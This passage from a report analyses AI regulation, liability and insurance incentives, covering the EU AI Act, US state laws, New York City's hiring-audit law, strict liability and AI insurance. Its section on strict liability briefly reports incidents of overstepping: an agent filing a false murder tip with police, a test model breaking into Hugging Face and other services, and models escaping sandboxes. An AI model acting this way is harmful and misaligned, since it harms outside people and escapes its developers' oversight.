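
The European Union explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A provider that builds before a standard exists may build the wrong thing, so waiting can save everyone money.

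The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. If a hiring-software company was ready for August 2026 and compliance costs it €1.2 million a year, it will spend €1.6 million over the extra 16 months, which a slower rival can avoid spending. The rival may also learn to expect further delays. Suppose preparing early would cost it €2 million, and preparing at the last minute would cost €3 million because it would have to redesign a finished product. If the duties are certain to apply, it should prepare early. If it sees only a 60% chance that they will ever apply in their present form, waiting has an expected cost of €1.8 million and is cheaper.

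The exemption for older systems, described in the previous section, gives providers a reason to launch early. The amendment clarifies that a provider that sells just one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties.

The amendment makes early safety work easier in one respect, by letting more providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. A lender can't easily check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group if it isn't allowed to record people's ethnicity.

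### California, New York and Colorado

Three US states have passed prominent AI laws, but only California's was in force by December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| Main target | Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Companies that build or use automated tools for decisions such as lending |
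| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | The same | Document the tool, notify people, explain refusals and offer human review |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $20,000 per violation |

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four main duties for the developers SB 53 covers. They must publish a framework for managing such risks, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents.

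SB 53's fine is a weak incentive for a large developer. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it $600 million. Bad publicity may matter more, since a published framework lets journalists, customers and staff compare what a developer promised with what it did. But SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little.

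New York's law started out stricter than California's and moved towards it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Some differences remain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's financial regulator will have broad powers to write detailed rules and enforce them.

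OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. They may expect the law to cost them little because they already do most of what it requires. They may also prefer similar rules in two large states to a different set in each, or want their rivals to have the same duties.

Colorado's law is the closest to the loan example. Its 2024 predecessor would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, 2026). In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

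The remaining requirements mostly concern information. Companies must document a tool's intended uses, tell people about it before a decision and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue. The new law therefore encourages explainability and some accountability, but no longer directly requires a fairer system. A lender that started preparing in 2024 may have paid for work that the state never required.

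How much a lender would owe under the $20,000 penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations. If the court treated each unexplained refusal as a separate violation, 2,000 of them could cost the lender $40 million.

### Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery

Employees can tell a regulator about breaches that it would never find by itself. Suppose five employees of the loan-scoring company know about the missing tests, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 14%. Including the regulator's own 2% chance of finding the breach, the total chance of discovery is about 16%. The expected fine is then about €4.8 million, so the company would do the tests.

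SB 53 is meant to make reporting safer for employees, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk summarizes its rules. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting serious dangers to the authorities, a supervisor or an internal investigator. It must offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates on each report and brief its directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the court can make the employer prove it acted for other reasons, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

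The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from it, according to the Assembly's analysis, so an outside tester who finds a problem isn't protected. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the protection of internal reports and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but thinks the law falls short overall. The low cap on fines, $1 million per violation, also limits what whistleblowers can achieve. With a 16% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $160,000 per violation.

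In the EU, the general law protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What Congress is considering

No federal law yet imposes duties like these on the developers of the most advanced models, and the White House accord is voluntary. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Two of them would add stricter controls:

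- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which also isn't law, would go further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development.

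Compulsory approval before release would largely solve the problem of detecting violations. A developer can't hide a public release, so it would almost certainly be caught if it released a model without approval, and the penalty could include losing all sales from that model. The regulator would have the difficult job of telling safe models from dangerous ones, and would delay both while it decided. Approval also wouldn't reveal how a company uses a model internally before release, whereas evaluators inside the company might.

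### Few audits in New York City

The best evidence on how companies respond to an AI law comes from New York City. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software.

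The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents in October and November 2023. Each acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers in case they had missed something.

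| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The rest may not have broken the law, since some may not use such software and others may have sent notices to applicants privately. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used identical software, only the one that gave it more weight could need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

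The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Their sample also wasn't typical of the city's employers, since it came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, plus leading internship providers and employers already known to have published audits. Including that last group may have made publication look more common than it was.

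The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

The incentives would explain such a decision. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a full year. Suppose an employer's audit finds a ratio of 0.7. If publishing it creates a 10% chance of a discrimination case costing $10 million, the expected cost is $1 million. If hiding it creates a 5% chance of the full year's fine, the expected cost is about $27,000. The law therefore gives employers with the worst tools the strongest incentive not to publish their audits.

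### What employers changed

Some employers responded by using less AI. One told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether their candidates are better off, because nobody audits the human recruiters who replace the software.

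There is less evidence that anyone improved the software. Most employers rent their tools from specialist vendors, who have no duties under the law. Still, 5 of the 19 audits the researchers found in an initial search in the summer of 2023 came from vendors, so customers who need an audit can apparently give a vendor a reason to arrange one. But an audit only measures bias, and the researchers could not tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen.

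In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit which found that the city had done little to enforce the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Enforcement relied on complaints, but when state auditors phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. City officials had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

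If all 17 were real violations, the city had found at most about 6% of them, even though anyone could read the documents online. At that rate, the expected fine would be about $32,000 per violation, even if the city charged the maximum for a full year. Employers could avoid this kind of scrutiny by ignoring the law completely and publishing nothing, because the city had picked the 32 companies from lists of those that had published audits.

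The city department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to handle complaints better and use more technical expertise. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Few job seekers know when software has rejected them, so the chance of a violation being discovered will probably stay low.

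### Has the EU's law changed anything yet?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, because they were postponed until December 2027. Some companies may have started to prepare, but the delay removed much of the pressure to finish.

There is more evidence on general-purpose models. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the year the EU's duties for these models began and California passed SB 53. Given the timing, the laws may have encouraged these companies, but several leading developers already had frameworks before either law applied to them, and the report describes most risk management as still voluntary.

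Even a law that only requires what developers already do could keep them from stopping later. The race models in an earlier section would predict that a developer under pressure from a rival might drop a voluntary framework. If the law prevented that, these counts would miss the effect because the number of frameworks would stay the same.

A stronger test would examine the systems themselves. After December 2027, researchers could compare hiring tools, which the Act treats as high-risk, with similar business software that it does not, and check whether the hiring tools became more resistant to unusual inputs and attacks. The researchers would have to leave out older designs that the Act exempts.

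### Costs, large companies and box-ticking

Critics of these laws say compliance is expensive and favours large companies. Much of the work costs about the same whatever a company's size. If documentation and testing cost €400,000 a year, that is 8% of revenue for a company earning €5 million, but 0.04% for one earning €1 billion. Some European startups fear they will lose ground to American and Chinese rivals that don't face these costs at home. The EU has conceded part of the argument, acknowledging in its amendment that late standards and missing regulators made the burden heavier than expected.

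Lawmakers have tried to protect smaller companies. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU sets lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized companies, and the amendment lets all of them use a simpler system for managing quality. Exemptions have a drawback, because a rejected loan applicant suffers the same harm whether the lender's supplier is large or small. A small company with a good product may also benefit from an official standard, since it doesn't have a well-known name to reassure buyers.

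Critics also argue that companies will complete the paperwork without changing their systems. New York City's experience partly supports this, since its law led to a few audits but no clear improvement in the software. The EU's reliance on self-assessment creates the same risk. A provider can thoroughly document how its model might fail in a recession and then sell the model unchanged.

*Null Compliance* partly defends paperwork. It suggests that the law is most likely to work by making employers stop, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. Written records also make it easier for a regulator to investigate later. This defence is more convincing for companies that want to find their own faults.

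Regulators could reduce box-ticking by testing systems themselves. For a lending model, they could submit several hundred invented applications, including some from seasonal workers and some with hidden instructions, and fine the provider for serious failures even if its documents were in order. They would need skilled staff and access to the model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, and the European Union's amendment calls on the Commission to give the Office enough technical experts and money to do its job. The staff and money it receives will affect developers' incentives at least as much as the size of the maximum fine.

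## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the harm they cause?

A lawsuit can make a company compensate the person it harmed, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the government. The victim also doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent harm if the law covers the harm, the victim can prove the case and the company can pay. Many AI cases fail at least one of these conditions. Product liability law rarely covers a refused loan, opaque systems make claims hard to prove, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. Insurance can help with the last problem if insurers check how careful their clients are, but many insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies.

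### What each rule makes a developer do

Under negligence, a company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for harm it causes even if it took care. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 US case about a barge that broke loose, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

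Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance that an AI model causes a $500 million harm in a given year from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the safeguard is well worth its cost. The table shows the developer's expected damages, plus the cost of the safeguard if the developer installs it. The table assumes that installing the safeguard counts as reasonable care.

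| Rule | Most the developer can lose | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with it | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500m | $10m | $7m | Yes |
| Negligence, if victims always prove fault | $500m | $10m | $2m | Yes |
| Negligence, if victims prove fault one time in ten | $500m | $1m | $2m | No |
| Strict liability | $100m | $2m | $3m | No |
| Negligence, if victims always prove fault | $100m | $2m | $2m | Could go either way |

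A negligence rule can give the developer the bigger incentive, because a careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. But a developer that can pay damages in full installs the safeguard only if victims would prove fault more than 20% of the time.

Strict liability also affects whether the developer sells the model at all. Even with the safeguard, the model causes $5 million of expected harm a year. If the model earns $4 million a year, the developer would withdraw it under strict liability, but under negligence would pay for the safeguard and keep selling. Withdrawal protects the public if the model isn't worth the danger, but it is a loss if customers benefit by much more than they pay.

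A developer under strict liability also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would expect. If its researchers found a $1 million method of halving the remaining risk, it would save $2.5 million a year in expected damages. Under negligence it would save nothing, because it already takes the precautions a court would consider reasonable. This matters in AI because safety methods change quickly and judges may know little about the newest ones.

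### When the developer can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, the safeguard reduces expected harm by $5 million. But a developer that can lose only $100 million would reduce its expected damages by just $1 million, so it doesn't spend the $2 million the safeguard costs. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer money only if the developer had more than $200 million to lose.

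In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed liability for parties that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A negligence rule works better than strict liability when a developer has too few assets to pay, because taking care removes its whole liability rather than part of it. But AI cases can also involve carelessness that is hard to prove, which strict liability handles better.

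The largest developers can pay ordinary claims. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. But a company that could lose at most $100 billion could not pay for a $500 billion catastrophe, so it would be in the same position as the small developer above. Companies can also deliberately limit what they could lose by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

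Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases if the same fault could have caused a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a weakness causes 20 minor incidents for every $500 million disaster. The small developer could not pay $400 million of the damages for the disaster, so a court would add a twentieth of that amount, $20 million, to the damages for each minor incident. The safeguard would then save the developer the full $5 million a year, so the developer would install it. The method fails if a disaster comes without smaller incidents first, and US courts limit how far such damages can exceed the victim's actual loss.

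Criminal penalties can punish people whom damages can't, because a manager can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

### Proving fault in an opaque system

To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to show what the company did wrong and that this caused the harm. Charles (2026) points out in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, nobody may have recorded the evidence that connects them. Charles, a lawyer, faced a small version of this problem when he tried to find out why Meta had restricted his law firm's advertising.

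Poor records therefore protect careless developers. An earlier section showed a bank's expected bill rising when it kept good records, but for a careful company the effect can be the reverse. These invented figures show what two developers could expect to pay on a $10 million claim:

| Developer | No records | Good records | No records, and the court presumes fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $1m | $7m | $8m |
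| Careful | $1m | $0.2m | $8m |

Without records, victims rarely win against a careful or a careless developer, so taking care saves a developer no money. Only the careful developer would keep records, because they would help clear its name. If courts presumed fault whenever records were missing, both developers would keep them, and the careless one could save $6.8 million by becoming careful.

The same reasoning applies to research on why a model fails. An engineer's report that a model gives dangerous medical answers could prevent injuries, but it could also become a victim's best evidence if the company released the model anyway. Under strict liability, the company has less reason to worry about such a report, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness. But the victim must still prove that the model caused the harm, so a developer would have some reason to prefer a system nobody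 can explain.

It is hard to know how often companies keep systems opaque for this reason, since they also want to protect trade secrets and many models are difficult to explain. A company also has less to disclose if it keeps no logs or doesn't read them, as a recent case shows. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an Anthropic agent submitted a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic seems to have discovered this only months later, when it searched its agents' activity logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose any such incidents they knew about.

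### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes certain kinds of harm, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence.

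The directive addresses opacity. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules move developers towards the last column of the table, where missing records hurt the company.

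The directive gives developers a stronger incentive to make systems robust than to make their decisions fair or well explained. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A driver whose car misreads a road sign and crashes would have a claim under it, but the fruit picker would not if a bank's model wrongly refused her a loan and she couldn't buy a van.

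The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her more. It covered claims based on fault, which could include discrimination where national law allowed such claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims now have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence rules for harms outside the product directive.

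National courts can still be strict. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that "users can check for themselves". If other courts agree, developers won't be able to avoid liability for wrong answers just by adding a warning, and will have more reason to make their systems give fewer of them.

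### What has happened in American courts

In the US, liability for injuries is mostly a matter of state law. The leading cases concern chatbots and driver-assistance systems:

| Case | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI | The app exposed minors to self-harm and manipulation | Pending |
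| Suit by the parents of Bowen Wan against OpenAI | ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, and she died | Pending, filed in October 2026 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Tesla's Autopilot was defective and contributed to a fatal crash | Decided in 2025, with a $243 million verdict against Tesla |
| *Huang v. Tesla* | Autopilot steered a car into a barrier and killed the driver | Settled in 2024 |

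In the Garcia case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the mother could proceed with product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The company settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective. The settlement terms are secret, so other developers can't tell how much the alleged design faults cost the company.

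The Benavides verdict is more informative. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached down for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for, which is a complaint about robustness. The jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

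In the same case, Tesla said it could not find crucial data from the crash, but an expert hired by the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Few victims could afford such an expert, and chatbot users have no equivalent of the car's computer to examine, because the records are on the developer's servers.

Juries have also found for Tesla. In 2023, a California jury decided that Autopilot was not to blame for another fatal crash. Developers can't predict from these results what a design choice will cost them, so they have less incentive to choose the safer design.

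### The argument for strict liability

Calls for strict liability grew in 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that the model had breached at least three other services.

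US courts already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI fits this description because developers themselves say no safeguard is perfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to read the latest research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the customer using it "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either.

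Deven Desai, a professor of business law, makes a similar case in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Desai traces strict liability to an 1868 English decision, which held that a person who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does. A model that escapes from a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer system, is a close parallel. Desai adds that AI companies have strengthened such claims by publicly describing the dangers of their own models, as Anthropic did at length when it filed to sell shares to the public in October.

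Existing law limits strict liability for dangerous activities in two ways. The rule doesn't apply to activities in common use, and many people use chatbots. Desai thinks lawyers could get round this for experimental models that most people can't use. The rule also traditionally covers physical harm, while the break-ins of 2026 mostly exposed data. Porcaro thinks state legislatures could extend it, or courts might, especially when a cyberattack causes physical damage. Even then, it would do little for someone refused a loan.

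### Open models and market power

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open models and could push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Developers of open models can't charge users for the risk of liability. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a $50 million harm. If the model's developer is liable for all of it, its expected bill is $5 million a year. A developer that sells access could cover this by adding $500 to each customer's annual fee. A developer that gives the model away earns nothing from these companies and can't monitor their use or withdraw a faulty version, so it might stop releasing models. Strict liability is meant to deter releases that do more harm than good, but here it could also deter releases that would benefit society overall.

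The EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business, so the volunteer or university that wrote it is not liable for defects. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for them, which gives it a reason to test what it downloads.

Strict liability could increase market concentration because a provider that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to offer their services itself. For example, if a start-up uses a general-purpose model to give legal advice, the model's provider might be liable for bad advice that it had no chance to check. The provider could inspect the start-up, charge it more, or launch its own legal service, where it would control the safeguards and keep the profits. Large developers can also absorb an occasional huge damages award more easily than small ones.

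Strict liability might, however, move dangerous work to small, judgment-proof companies. A small company that would go bankrupt after any serious accident pays less of the true cost of its risks than a large one. Requiring developers to hold insurance would reduce that advantage but make it harder for them to enter the market.

There is also a political dispute over whether liability should replace regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to commentators who use it as an argument against regulation. Economic arguments mostly support Marcus's position. Damages come after the harm, and a judgment-proof company may not pay them, while a rule can require safeguards in advance. But a regulator may not know which safeguards are worth the cost, and a developer facing the full cost of an accident has a reason to find out.

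### Was Character.AI judgment-proof?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It attributed the filing to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.ai then auctioned its assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists two winning bids: more than $32 million from a company called Smirks and Pangs for the app, brand and models, and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. The court will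 consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

The company can't pay a large award. The two bids together come to about a fifth of the verdict against Tesla, and secured lenders would be paid before people with injury claims. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, people with claims would generally have to seek a share of the sale money rather than sue the new owner over what the old one did.

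But the judgment-proof theory is about how much care a company takes before an accident, and the bankruptcy is weak evidence about that. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so it was not a tiny company when the alleged harms occurred. It also didn't fail mainly because of lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company called its legal costs enormous but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

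Its conduct also fits the theory badly. In November 2025, facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, and lost some of its most devoted users as a result. Legal pressure apparently changed the product while the company still had something to lose, though nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of regulators and bad publicity.

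Injured people can't easily recover money that a company has already paid out to its owners. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. The first lawsuit over a suicide came two months later. The families in the early cases also sued Google, which can afford to pay and joined the settlement. Other victims may not have a rich company to sue.

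### How insurers can make developers more careful

Compulsory insurance could make a judgment-proof developer face the whole cost of its risks. Suppose the law required the small developer from the earlier example to hold $500 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair annual premium would be $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The developer would install the safeguard, because spending $2 million on it would save $5 million in premiums.

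The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily. It can lose only $100 million, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, less than a premium of $5 million or $10 million. Insurance therefore corrects the problem only if a law, a customer or an investor requires it.

Insurance can also make the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place, it might charge everyone $7.5 million. The developer would pay the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the insurer would bear the loss, so the $2 million safeguard would save the developer nothing. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, helps only a little. Even a deductible of $100 million, all that the developer has, would make the safeguard worth just $1 million to it.

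The insurer therefore has to find out what the developer does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the ways insurers do this in other industries. They set each client's premium according to its risk, monitor clients, refuse to cover those that don't follow certain practices, and investigate claims and reject them if the client broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

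Insurers don't always do these things well. The same analysis describes critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, and of clients who complied only superficially or hid information to avoid liability. It concludes that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates.

The paper also argues that insurance is most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, where markets do least and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A law that made every AI company buy modest cover for everyday risks would therefore achieve little. The paper favors requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, without letting them use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the developer. Payments to a captive stay within the corporate group, and the captive has little reason to challenge its owner.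 Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

### Why insurers are withdrawing

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposes four government interventions to build an AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up AI adoption.

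One reason for the retreat is that AI losses can all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim over its lending model. If the banks use unrelated models, the insurer can expect about $100 million in claims a year, and the total will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If they all use the same provider's model and a single flaw affects every bank, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. An insurer with less than $10 billion would then be judgment-proof itself.

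Insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few for AI. Even these may be a poor guide to future losses, because a new model may behave differently from the older models involved in those claims.

Insurance exclusions could make well-funded deployers more careful, because they bear their own losses. A bank without cover may test its model more thoroughly or demand that the provider promise to compensate it for failures. Companies with few assets don't have this incentive, and the people they harm lose a source of compensation. Both kinds of company also lose the insurer's inspections.

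Some specialist insurers have started to cover AI failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses caused by faulty AI tools such as chatbots. The policy pays when a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. This puts a price on one part of robustness, since a model that deteriorates in new conditions should cost more to insure. It doesn't reward developers for explaining a model's decisions, unless that helps the insurer assess the risk.

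### Could developers insure one another?

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers, who would own it and share its losses as policyholders. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani think the courts are too slow and poorly equipped for this, partly because lawyers settle most lawsuits without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

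The incentive comes from sharing losses. Suppose five members split every claim equally, and one of them could install the $2 million safeguard, which prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. That member would save only $1 million itself, so it wouldn't install the safeguard voluntarily. The other four would save $4 million between them, so they would vote to require it. They also know enough about building AI to recognise a poor safeguard, which an ordinary insurer might not.

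A single mutual insurer would have no need to lower its standards to win clients, as competing insurers may do. Its members would also benefit from any research into new safeguards that it paid for. But the members are also business rivals. They might refuse to share details of their models, use safety standards to hold back a smaller competitor, or agree on weak standards that cost them all less. Competition authorities would also scrutinize their discussions.

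American nuclear operators share risk similarly. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. The law limits the operators' liability to roughly this amount, so the public could bear the rest of a larger disaster. An AI mutual with five or six members would have the same problem. A catastrophe that bankrupted one developer might also destroy the market value of the others just when they had to pay.

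### Does liability make other industries safer?

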